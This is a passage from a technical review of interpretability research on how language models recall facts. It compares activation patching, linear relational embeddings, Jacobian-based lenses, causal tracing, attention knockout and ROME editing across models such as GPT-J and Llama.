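| | Patch, 47.8% | LRE, 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct if | the true answer appears within 20 tokens | the first token matches the model's own |
| Attempts | 28 target layers | one |
| Source layer | average over all layers | one layer chosen for the relation |
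| Text around the subject | Wikipedia passages | a prompt about the relation, with solved examples |
| Companies tested | those GPT-J names within 20 tokens | those it names immediately, after eight examples |

Some of these differences favour the patch, but the choice of a good source layer favours the LRE. The LRE has the higher figure on six of the 12 relations in the probe comparison, including object superclass (85 against 54.8 per cent) and star constellations (41 against 18.4 per cent).

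Comparing different relations under the same method is safer. The patch's scores for currencies and chief executives are only about three points apart, while the LRE's are 52 points apart. Whatever makes chief executives so hard for a linear map barely affects the patch, which still uses the model's non-linear layers.

The failure doesn't show that no linear map could find the names. An LRE approximates how the model itself gets from subject to answer, and a map trained directly on the answers might do better. Christ and colleagues trained compact sets of linear maps on the same dataset, and these fitted its facts much better than maps made from Jacobians, which averaged 41 per cent. But much of that advantage may come from fitting the training examples. On unseen subjects in a larger dataset, the trained maps averaged 42 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for always guessing the most common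 answer.

The LRE for chief executives isn't useless, either. Hernandez and colleagues also ran their maps in reverse, to calculate how a subject's vector would have to change for the model to give a different answer:

Δs = W†(o′ − o)

Here o and o′ are the output vectors for the old and new answers, and W† is an approximate inverse of W. Adding Δs to the subject's vector changed GPT-J's answer to the intended one for 31 per cent of companies and 98 per cent of currencies. Even where the map is a poor readout, it can capture some of the directions in the vector that influence the answer.

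### Readouts that leave out the relation

The number of possible answers can't fully explain why chief executives are so hard for a linear map, because capitals also differ for almost every subject and LREs handle them well. In October 2026, Rohweder and colleagues found the same contrast on OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model. Faithfulness was 87.5 per cent for capitals (seven of the eight countries left in the test) and 7.5 per cent for people's fathers. They suspected that the difference lay in the subject's hidden state, and that a linear map works when that state already makes the answer prominent before anyone asks for it.

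To test this, they adapted the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. This lens also averages Jacobians, but over 1,000 varied prompts instead of eight examples of one relation:

J(ℓ) = mean of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

Here t is the position of the hidden state at layer ℓ, and t′ is that position or any later one. The average therefore measures how a state tends to affect what the model writes, both immediately and later. Multiplying a state by J(ℓ) and then by the unembedding matrix gives a ranked list of words the state makes more likely. Setting J(ℓ) to the identity matrix gives the ordinary logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues found the lists noisy and mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers, so they provide little information about a subject's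 earliest states.

The lens also gives each word a direction in the model's vectors, and researchers can change the model's output by adding or swapping these directions. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports tests on 19 language models with up to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding a word's direction about halfway through the model made that word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for at least 92 per cent of the words tested.

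An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues bears directly on what a patched subject contributes. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, they replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" across a band of middle layers. The same swap changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the ones for China, as one would expect if the vector supplies the country's identity and later layers look up whatever fact the prompt asks for. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

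Rohweder and colleagues narrowed the Jacobian lens to one type of subject at a time. For countries, they put other countries into the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and computed a Jacobian for each. Their entity lens then scores a subject e by its difference from these reference subjects:

EL(e) = mean of J(i)(s(e) − s(i))

They checked how highly this lens ranked the answer the model gives when asked about a relation. The lens uses neither the wording of the relation nor examples of it. Yet across 28 relations, the median rank of the answer had a correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the LRE. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when they left out each type of subject in turn, and it changed little when they controlled for how common the answer tokens were.

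For capitals, the model's answer typically ranked about seventh in the whole vocabulary. For chief executives it ranked about 32,000th, which fits the idea that companies' vectors don't make their chief executives prominent. But currencies ranked almost as low, at about 31,000th, and their LRE was still 40 per cent faithful, compared with 5 per cent for chief executives. Rohweder and colleagues found that the lens predicts poorly when a relation has very few possible answers or hundreds of them. With two options, a map can be right even if the answer isn't prominent, while hundreds of names tend to defeat it whether or not the answer is prominent.

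A second experiment tested which part of an LRE determines the relation. In the formula βWs + b, only the first term depends on the subject. Rohweder and colleagues took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, all of which the model answered correctly. The LRE for capitals got 12 of them right. When they replaced its first term with the one from the LRE for largest cities, the result still gave 12 correct capitals. Using b alone gave none, and using a first term from the entity lens gave 7. So in this case b mostly determines the relation, and the first term determines the country. In the patch test, the template similarly sets the relation and the patched state supplies the subject. They couldn't repeat the experiment for currencies, because at the same setting the currency LRE was right for only one country in ten.

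In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) describe a way of storing facts that would fit these results. They trained one-layer models on random facts and found that each subject's vector was roughly a sum of vectors for all its attributes, from which a small network selected the one that the relation called for. When they gave the subjects suitable new vectors for a new set of facts, the same network worked without retraining. The success of the entity lens on capitals suggests that OLMo stores facts in a similar way, but it is a correlation and doesn't show that the LRE uses the same information as the lens.

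The correlation also depends on the model and the prompt. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.69 in the six other models Rohweder and colleagues tested. It was lowest on GPT-J, the model used in the original patching experiment, and the plain logit lens did slightly better than the test on that model. On Qwen3 8B, adding a line break before the neutral prompt raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.66. Rohweder and colleagues also chose each LRE's layer and scaling factor using the same subjects they scored it on, so the faithfulness figures are somewhat optimistic. Linearity may also be unstable. Hernandez and colleagues saw little change when they reworded their prompts for GPT-J, but Rohweder and colleagues cite *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) as finding that linearity varied with the model, the layer and the phrasing.

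Some of the entity lens's failures may help explain a low score in the patch test. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the lens's top token was "whistlebl", apparently because the model connected the surname with a law firm known for its work on whistleblowing. For the star "rho01 Cnc", it produced "machining" and "manufacturing", since CNC also stands for computerised numerical control. In both cases, the state at the end of the name seems to represent something other than the intended subject. The patch scored lowest on GPT-J for star constellations, at 18.4 per cent, and the probe did no better. If GPT-J misreads star names in the same way, both methods were applied to vectors that did not represent the intended stars.

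## Which source and target layers give the answer

Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched every source layer of GPT-J into every target layer. For each relation, they plotted a curve of accuracy at each source layer under the lenient rule. A heatmap uses colour to show the success rate for each pair of layers, with source layers running from left to right and target layers from bottom to top.

Across the heatmaps, success is highest in the lower left, where vectors from early and middle layers go into early and middle layers. It drops towards the right, for late source layers, and towards the top, for late target layers. The curves show only the drop for late source layers, because they use the best target layer for each text. In these curves, accuracy changed far more from layer to layer for chief executives than for substance phase. The patch consistently beat the trained probe in early layers,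 and almost all the cases where the probe did better were in late layers.

The early successes don't show that GPT-J looks up a country's currency in its first few layers. Two limiting cases, in which the model's design fixes much of the outcome in advance, show why.

### Two limiting cases

Take a subject that is a single token, such as "France", and call the embedding layer 0. In GPT-J the embedding depends only on the token, because information about position comes in later, through attention. If a researcher copies the embedding of "France" over the embedding of "x" in "The official currency of x", the model now has exactly the input it would get from "The official currency of France". Every later vector is the same too, and the model writes "euro", since the known-facts filter would otherwise have removed France. The success rate for such subjects is 100 per cent by construction. Yet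 no layer had run when the researcher copied the vector, so the success shows nothing about retrieval in the source run. (GPT-2 adds position information to its embeddings, so there the match would only be approximate.)

The published heatmaps start at layer 1, so they omit this case, but their lower left corner is right next to it. After one or two layers, the state for "France" is still the embedding plus a few additions. We would expect high success there if the reading model does the whole lookup itself.

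With longer names, the last token's representation must first take in information from the rest of the name. Patching in the embedding of "States" would turn the template into "The official currency of States", which might still lead to "dollar", but for most names the last token alone is less likely to give the right answer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested how the representation changes across layers with a template that asks for a description. It lists a few examples, such as "Syria: Country in the Middle East", and ends with "x". In Vicuna 13B, they patched the representation of the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into the same layer it came from. The model described a country in the United Kingdom at layers 1 and 2, a royal title at layer 4, and Diana herself at layer 6. In Pythia 12B, another open model, "Alexander the Great" led first to Great Britain, then to the Great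 Depression, and only at layer 5 to Alexander.

A similar rise and fall appears when the prompt requires no factual recall. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that Llama 2 7B splits into several tokens and copied the last token's state into the input of the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". The success rate climbed steeply from about layer 3 or 4, reached 64 per cent with vectors from layers 5 to 7, and then declined. No layer worked for 22.6 per cent of the words. Since the model only had to retrieve the word itself, a peak in the early layers can be explained without assuming that the model retrieved an attribute.

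Studies using other methods also find that models assemble words and names in early layers. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, patched twelve models and found that this assembly takes one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, which GPT-J also uses, and five to ten in models with learned absolute positions. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that the last token of a multi-token name loses information about individual tokens in early layers, which may be a sign of the same process.

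Factual recall depends on the MLP outputs that carry the subject's name. Kaplan and colleagues split single-token country names into two tokens and asked Llama 2 7B for the capitals. When they removed these outputs, which occurred in about 5 per cent of layers, accuracy fell from 88 to 41 per cent. Removing the same number of outputs at random lowered it to 74 per cent.

The earliest successful source layer is therefore an upper bound on when the subject becomes identifiable, because by that layer the state identifies the subject well enough for the reading model to answer this particular question. It gives no such bound for the attribute, because we can't tell which run supplied the currency. The model may have begun to add facts about the country in the source run, a process called subject enrichment, or the reading model may have found the currency entirely by itself after the patch.

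The other limiting case is at the top of the heatmap, where the vector is patched in after the last layer. When the slot is the template's last token, this is the logit lens, and the template has no effect on the first generated token. If the vector also came from the last layer, that token is the model's prediction for the next word of the source sentence, which might be "in" after "The band toured the United States".

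A vector patched in after the last layer can affect the remaining 19 tokens only by producing the token "in". Attention in each layer reads the states that the previous layer produced, so no layer reads the patched state. The model continues as if the text had been "The official currency of x in". If "dollar" appears later in that continuation, it probably came from the template, so the top row of the heatmap can be above zero even if the subject contributed nothing.

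### Why late layers do worse

Ghandeharioun and colleagues explain the drop at late source layers by the model's training objective. The model is trained to predict the next word, so its late states represent more of that word and less of the subject. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) describes the same shift in Patchscopes outputs, which mainly reflect the current token at early layers and increasingly reflect the next token at later ones. Hernandez and colleagues' finding that linear relational embeddings kept working at late layers only when the next word was the attribute also supports this explanation.

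At a fixed target layer, something about the vectors from late source layers must cause this drop. The source layer doesn't affect how many layers remain after the patch or what traces of the placeholder are left, since both depend on the target layer. In their word-repetition experiment, Kaplan and colleagues always patched at the input, where all the layers remain and no layer has yet processed the original "X", but success still fell for later source layers.

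Another possible explanation is that a late vector has a form that early layers can't use, even if it still identifies the subject. Results from Li and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B suggest that this matters. When they patched only from layer 15 into the first layer, scores across six relations ranged from 0.04 to 0.22, so the low score for currencies was typical. Under the lenient rule, the range was 0.21 to 0.73. Layer 15 is in the middle of this 32-layer model, so a turn towards the next word seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Some of the gap comes from counting the best of 32 target layers.

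Two experiments could separate these explanations. The first would compare source texts such as "The band toured the United States" and "The pound fell against the United States", the second of which is likely to continue with "dollar". If late layers failed only on the first kind of text, the next-word explanation would gain support. The second experiment would fit a map from late states to earlier ones, using subjects that are not in the test. If patching worked again after the mapping, the late states must still have carried the information in a form the model could not use directly. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that a more expressive mapping might help, but they left that for future work.

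The drop at late target layers has two possible causes. One is that the model has too few layers left for the lookup. The other is that a late patch overwrites the whole vector, erasing any information the slot had already received from the words "official currency of". In GPT-J, patching at target layer 24 leaves four layers to bring the relation back in through attention and find the answer, and patching at layer 28 leaves none.

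The other cause is the original placeholder, which the patch leaves unchanged in the layers below the target layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. When they patched "Paris Hilton" into the description template in Vicuna 13B, the model described her at layers 5 and 6. At layer 7 it output "Placeholder for a variable or concept", and at layer 10 "x is a placeholder". The same happened with Dwayne Johnson from layer 7 and with James Bond at layer 10, but the model still described Queen Victoria correctly at layer 10. Their examples from Pythia 12B show no such failures in the first ten layers. The source and target layers were equal in these runs, so both changed together, but an output that describes "x" almost certainly came from the placeholder.

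Which generated tokens this can affect depends on where the slot is. Suppose the patch overwrites the state at position p after layer t. For every position after p, attention in layer k then works as follows:

k ≤ t: reads the state of the original placeholder

k > t: reads the patched state, or a state computed from it

If the slot is the last token of the template, the placeholder "x" can't affect the first generated token. The model predicts that token from position p, where the patch has replaced everything, and earlier positions can't attend forward to p. The placeholder can only affect the output from the second generated token on, because that token passes through t layers where it still attends to the original placeholder. At target layer 20, that is 20 of GPT-J's 28 layers.

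When the slot is inside the template, as in "The capital of X is", the token "is" attends to the original "X" in layers 1 to t, so the original "X" can affect even the first generated token. Only a patch at layer 0 avoids this contamination entirely.

The original test put the slot last, so the first generated token was safe from contamination. But "The official currency of x" often continues with "is the dollar", which puts the answer two tokens after the safe one. A template such as "France euro, Japan yen, x" would make the answer the first token, provided the known-facts filter used the same format. If success on that token still fell at late target layers, contamination could not be the reason.

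A more direct experiment would keep the usual template and stop later tokens from attending to the slot in layers 1 to t. The number of layers after the patch would stay the same, so any recovery would suggest that the placeholder caused the decline, while a continued decline would suggest that too few layers remained. Ghandeharioun and colleagues mention patching several layers at once as another possible remedy, but they didn't test either approach. Until someone does, the top half of the heatmaps doesn't show the layer at which GPT-J can no longer look up a currency.

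### Two-hop questions

Questions that require two facts offer another way to study target layers. To complete "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", a model has to identify Microsoft, called the bridge entity, and then Satya Nadella. Models can often recall each fact separately but fail to combine them, possibly because they identify the bridge entity when few layers remain for the second lookup.

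Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried to give the second lookup more layers to run in. They ran Vicuna 13B on "the company that created Visual Basic Script" and replaced the state for "of" in "The current CEO of" with the state of the last token from that run. The first lookup could then take place in the source run, while the second started from the chosen target layer. They generated 1,104 two-hop questions and kept the 46 for which the model could answer each step separately.

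With patching, the model answered 50 per cent of these questions, compared with 19.6 per cent in plain text and 35.7 per cent when the prompt began with "Let's think step by step."

Patching produced 23 correct answers and the plain prompt produced 9, but the patched model had many more attempts. Vicuna 13B has 40 layers, and a question counted as solved if any of the 1,600 layer pairs produced the answer, whereas the plain prompt had one attempt. The step-by-step prompt also had to reach its answer within 20 tokens, which leaves little room for any steps. No whole number of correct answers out of 46 gives its score of 35.71 per cent, but 15 out of 42 does, so the researchers may have scored that method on fewer questions. They present the experiment as a proof of concept and point out that the patch used their knowledge of where each question divides.

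The choice of questions also favoured good results. In 33 of the 46, the bridge entity was a country, as in a question about the capital of the country a food comes from. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tested 41 models on two-hop questions without letting them write out the steps. The best models answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly when the bridge was a country, but only about 6 per cent when it was a year. Leaving in questions that allowed shortcuts, such as those whose subject and answer often appear together in training texts, roughly tripled the average score. A model could connect sushi with the Japanese language without working out the country, and the 46 questions weren't screened for such shortcuts.

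The effect of the layers is more informative than the overall score. For most source layers, patching worked best into target layers 6 to 16, and it succeeded more often when the target layer was no later than the source layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that by the later layers the model has already processed "The current CEO of" and can no longer incorporate the company into the result. This template had no "x" for the model to describe, so having too few layers left after the patch is a more likely cause of failure here, although later tokens could still attend to the original "of".

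### Back-patching

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested the lack of layers more directly, with questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They first used the description template to find the layer at which the bridge entity, John Lennon, becomes decodable at "Imagine", and the layer at which the answer, Yoko Ono, becomes decodable at the final "is". In questions the models answered correctly, the bridge became decodable at an earlier layer than the answer, on average.

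They then took two-step questions that a model failed even though it could answer each step separately. They ran the full question, saved a state from a later layer, and put it into an earlier layer at the same position in a second run. This method, called back-patching, sends a partly processed state through some of the layers again without changing the text or splitting the question.

| Model | Layers | Bridge first decodable (mean layer) | Answer first decodable (mean layer) | Failures repaired at "Imagine" (%) | Failures repaired at "is" (%) |
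|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 57.3 | 57.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 66.3 | 56.4 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 63.2 | 61.8 |

Back-patching repaired up to 66 per cent of the failures. In LLaMA 2 13B, the repairs at "Imagine" came mostly from lower source layers, around where the model finds the bridge, and none went into high target layers. At the final "is", they came mostly from upper source layers and went into lower target layers. Both patterns fit the idea that the second lookup needs more layers than the model has left.

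These percentages are again the best case, because a repair counted if any pair of layers worked. That gives a 40-layer model about 780 attempts per question. Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer without "Imagine" or without "the performer of", which rules out some lucky guesses. But they didn't report how often an unrelated vector would also fix the answer, which might not be rare with hundreds of attempts. They describe back-patching as an analysis tool and leave the choice of layers for practical use to later work.

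*Auto-Patching* (Jan, Tahory and colleagues, 2025) fixed the layers in advance, always patching layer 15 of LLaMA 2 7B into layer 8, and trained a classifier to choose the positions. On 1,024 two-hop questions, accuracy rose from 18.45 to 23.63 per cent, compared with 27.44 per cent for step-by-step prompting. The net gain was about 6 per cent of the questions the model had failed, far below the 41 to 42 per cent in the table for the same model. Part of the gap arises because Jan and colleagues kept questions whose separate facts the model doesn't know. The classifier also did little choosing, since it selected almost every position in each question.

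In a smaller experiment with 128 questions, Jan and colleagues varied the source and target layers together, keeping the source five layers above the target. Accuracy peaked with source layers 10 to 12 and then declined, so the best target layers were about 5 to 7.

Other results support the idea that models run out of layers. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) cites work by Yu and colleagues in which letting lower layers attend to higher ones improved multi-hop answers. Writing out the steps has a similar effect, because once "Microsoft" is in the text, the second lookup can start from layer 1. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o (2024) on questions whose separate facts it could supply. It answered 92.8 per cent of them with written steps and 7.6 per cent without.

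### Does the bridge entity come first?

All of this assumes that the model finds the bridge entity before the answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports logit-lens evidence for that order. In the model it examines, the transition comes at layer 5, after which the probability of the final answer begins to rise at the token for the second relation.

The averages in the table follow the same pattern, with some exceptions. In three of the four LLaMA models, the answer became decodable at the final token at an earlier layer, on average, than the bridge entity did. Biran and colleagues also argue that the bridge tends to appear later in questions the model gets wrong. That held in four of their six models, but in the other two the bridge appeared slightly earlier.

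Liu, Liu and colleagues (January 2026) challenged this order in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They applied the same decoding method to questions with two, three or four steps in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. On four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer became decodable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became decodable at the subject only at layer 5.6. They call this layer-order inversion. They propose that models recall likely answers from the context early, without working through every step, and that attention in deeper layers then selects among them.

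The averages support this in fewer cases than the title suggests. On two-step questions, the first bridge entity came well before the answer in both models. In GPT-J it also came first on four-step questions, at layer 5.4 on average, compared with 9.5 for the answer. The counts for individual questions are stronger evidence. In Llama 3, the answer came strictly earlier than the first bridge in 37.2 per cent of two-step questions, 46.0 per cent of three-step questions and 69.8 per cent of four-step questions. Liu and colleagues write that they saw no inversion on two-step questions, which is true of the averages but not of that 37.2 per cent. These counts include only questions where both entities were decodable, which was 116 of the 275 four-step questions that Llama 3 answered correctly.

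Noise could produce some of these inversions. Output from very early layers can be nearly random and often names well-known countries and cities, some of which happen to be the answer. The earliest success is especially vulnerable to this. If Liu and colleagues followed the earlier procedure in full, each source layer of Llama 3 had 96 chances to produce the right name, three for each of 32 target layers. When they removed the 90 per cent of outputs across the whole dataset that were least similar to the question, the gap on four-step questions shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2. When they filtered within each question instead, the gap was 0.8 layers.

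A more basic problem with both sides' evidence is that the reading model may have completed the lookup itself. A state that encodes "Imagine" together with "the performer of" could lead it to John Lennon even if the original run had not yet reached him. The earliest layers from which the two entities can be decoded therefore don't establish the order in which the model found them.

Back-patching also doesn't settle whether the model looks up facts in a fixed sequence. Liu and colleagues argue that putting a later state into an early layer makes the right answer easier to recall there, without a fixed sequence of lookups. Their account and the sequential one both predict that early target layers will help. A better test would take the questions where the answer appears first and block attention from the last token to the subject in the layers before that point. If the answer were still decodable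 at the same layer, it could not have come from the subject through that direct attention, and a guess from the rest of the question would be a more likely explanation.

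## How the successful layers fit with causal tracing and attention blocking

The heatmaps can't show whether GPT-J looked up a currency while it read the source text or only after the patch. Studies of factual recall in ordinary prompts, which involve a single run and no patch, suggest that a model collects facts about a subject over its early and middle layers, then picks out the relevant one in higher layers. This seems to conflict with the extraction results, where vectors from the first few layers often lead to the right answer.

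### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the hidden states that matter most when a model recalls a fact. They ran the 48-layer GPT-2 XL three times on each prompt. One prompt was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

In the first run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers save every hidden state. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so the model can no longer tell that the prompt is about the Space Needle, and "Seattle" becomes less likely. The third run starts with the same noise, but at one chosen token and layer the researchers put back the state from the first run. The model then continues without further interference. They repeat this for every token and layer, and measure how much each restored state helps:

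total effect = P(answer, clean) − P(answer, noised)

indirect effect = P(answer, noised with one state restored) − P(answer, noised)

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could state, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. Late states at the prompt's last token had a large indirect effect, which is unsurprising because the model predicts from there. The new finding was a second peak at the last token of the subject. Restoring the state at layer 15 there raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points, almost half of what the noise had taken away. (Meng and colleagues count layers from zero. Their appendix puts the restored probability at this peak at 15.0 per cent, a gain of only about 6.5 points, so one of the two figures is probably wrong.)

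They restored attention and MLP outputs separately to find out which parts of the layers were responsible. Restoring a single output made little difference, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, and restoring attention outputs raised it by only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

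In the experiment most relevant to extraction, Meng and colleagues restored a state at the subject's last token but held the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the noised run. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs did not cause this loss. An early state therefore seems to need processing by the MLPs above it before it can lead to the answer, and most of that processing is complete by the middle layers. However, the frozen outputs came from a noised subject, so they may have pushed the model towards wrong answers as well as removing the MLPs' contribution to the right one.

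Some prompts differ from these averages. In prompts about Windows Media Player and Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive states were at "Windows" and "Mitsubishi", and the last token of the name mattered little. A patch that copies only the last token's state might fail for such names even when the model encodes the fact.

### Attention blocking and the three stages

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied the connections between tokens in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). They used a method called attention knockout, which stops one position from attending to another in chosen layers by setting the attention weight between them to zero. A large drop in the answer's probability means that the prediction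 depended on that connection. They blocked several layers at once (nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J) because information blocked in one layer might pass through in the next.

Blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking its attention to the other words, which state the relation, lowered the probability by 35 to 45 per cent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation before information about the subject.

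By the time the subject's information moves, its last token already carries much related information. Geva and colleagues projected the state at that token onto the vocabulary, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and measured the share that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share, the attributes rate, rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. In GPT-J, the top tokens for the American footballer Joe Montana included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". The average embedding of a subject's tokens had a rate of only 11.5 per cent in GPT-J and 4.1 per cent in GPT-2 XL.

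This build-up is subject enrichment, the first of the three stages in their account. To find its source, they set the MLP or attention updates at the subject's last token to zero for ten layers at a time. In GPT-2 XL, removing early MLP updates cut the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88 per cent, while removing attention updates cut it by less than 30 per cent. The rate is a loose measure because it counts any associated word. The top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Jakarta" but also "Bangkok". Projection onto the vocabulary is also less reliable in early layers, so the measure may miss some early enrichment.

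In the second stage, the relation reaches the last position. In the third, attention heads, the parallel units within a layer's attention part, use the relation to extract the attribute from the enriched subject. Geva and colleagues counted an extraction whenever the top token of an attention update at the last position matched the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2 per cent of the prompts, compared with 31.3 per cent for MLP updates.

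In the cases of extraction, the answer had an average rank of 999.5 in the subject's state, roughly the top 2 per cent of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and the attention update moved it to first place. Attention therefore did more than copy a word that already dominated the state. The earlier finding that capitals are prominent in a country's state also suggests that enrichment happens before any question is asked, at least for some relations.

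The third stage may be less selective than this description implies. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, traced the contributions of individual heads in Pythia 2.8B. They found that some heads read mainly from the subject and others mainly from the relation. A relation head might promote many countries, whichever subject the prompt names. A subject head can promote "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country. Mixed heads do both, and MLPs also promote attributes that fit the relation. The model gives the right answer because several of these contributions promote it, although each alone may be too weak or too general. On this view, the patched state only has to favour "dollar" over the other currencies that the template already promotes.

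### What each method asks

| Method | What the researcher changes | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Restores one state in its own prompt after adding noise to the subject | Can this state bring the answer back here? |
| Attention knockout | Blocks attention between two positions in some layers | Does the model need this connection in these layers? |
| Extraction | Copies one state into another prompt, at any layer | Can the layers above the patch produce the answer from this state? |

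A layer can matter in one of these tests and not in another. Geva and colleagues make the same point about causal tracing, which tests where information is located, and attention knockout, which tests where it travels.

Causal tracing most resembles extraction, but it covers only the diagonal of the heatmap, because a restored state always goes back to the layer it came from. It also leaves the other subject tokens noised. An early state at "Needle" doesn't yet contain information from the rest of the name, and later layers can add only a noised version of it, so early states of long names work poorly in causal tracing, as they do in extraction.

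The average tracing peak, at layer 15 in the middle layers, depends partly on how many of the subjects have names of several tokens. With a one-token subject such as "France", restoring the embedding removes the noise completely, so the indirect effect at the embedding layer equals the total effect. The average peak therefore doesn't mark the first layer from which the model could recall a fact.

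### Early extraction and later enrichment

In an extraction run, a vector from source layer s goes into target layer t of a model with L layers. It passes through

layers 1 to s in the source run, then layers t + 1 to L in the template run.

If t is no higher than s, the vector skips no layers and goes through layers t + 1 to s twice. If t is higher than s, it skips layers s + 1 to t.

If a researcher copies GPT-J's layer 3 state for "France" into layer 3 of "The official currency of x", the MLPs in the remaining 25 layers of the template run can still enrich it. Patching can therefore succeed at an early layer even if most enrichment happens later.

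The enrichment account makes a riskier prediction when the patch skips the enrichment layers. If the researcher copies the same state from layer 3 into layer 20, it never passes through the MLPs of layers 4 to 20, and the frozen-MLP experiment suggests that it should lose most of its effect. The three-stage account predicts that attention will read from a vector that identifies France but holds few facts about it. Both accounts predict better results at the same target layer from a state that has already been through the middle layers, say from layer 16. If the model instead looked up facts only when the relation required them, a vector from layer 3 should do about as well as one from layer 16, provided both identified the country.

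Geva and colleagues ran a similar experiment inside ordinary prompts. In the input to the attention parts of later layers, they replaced the subject's current states with its states from the embedding layer or from layers 1, 5, 10 or 20. This reduced the extraction rate by up to 50 per cent. Doing the same with states from other positions had a weaker effect.

The loss from using early states may be close to the loss from removing the subject altogether, so this result doesn't mean that early states are half as useful as enriched ones. When Geva and colleagues blocked all attention from the last position to the subject, attention updates still matched the answer for 30.2 per cent of prompts, compared with 68.2 per cent normally. Some of the remaining matches could come from relation heads, or from subject information that other tokens had already picked up.

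An early vector could fail in a late layer because it lacks the needed facts or because its form is wrong for that layer. Asking the model to repeat the subject's name, using the same pair of layers, would help to separate the two explanations. If it could write "France" but not "euro", missing facts would be the more likely cause.

The position of the slot complicates this comparison. When the slot comes last in the prompt, a late patch also overwrites the relation information already gathered there. Geva and colleagues found that this information reaches the last position fairly early, so patching in even a fully enriched subject state might fail at layer 20. "The capital of X is" gives a cleaner test because patching X does not overwrite the relation information at "is", provided that enough layers remain for attention to carry the subject information from X to "is".

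The earlier two-hop experiment offers some support for the prediction, since patches worked more often when they skipped no layers, that is, when the target layer was no later than the source layer. But that experiment used a different model and a harder task, so it can't show that enrichment was the reason.

### Where a fact can be edited

Meng and colleagues took their tracing results as a guide to where a model stores facts, and tested this by changing its weights. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one matrix W in an MLP as a lookup table. A vector k, which the MLP computes from the subject's state, serves as the key, and the matrix returns a value. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first finds a value v that leads to "Paris", then changes the matrix so that the key returns it:

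Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Ŵk = v

C describes how keys vary across ordinary text, and using it helps limit the edit's effect on other facts. Λ is the vector that makes the second equation hold. Meng and colleagues found that, on average, edits carried over best to new wordings when applied in the middle layers at the subject's last token. They saw this as confirming the tracing results.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the match held for individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at nine layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work better at layers with a larger tracing effect. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained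 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

The ROME edits almost always worked, which weakens the result. Their average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods, and other tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests the layer explained less of the variation, 58.5 per cent on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to work on a noised subject, as in tracing itself.

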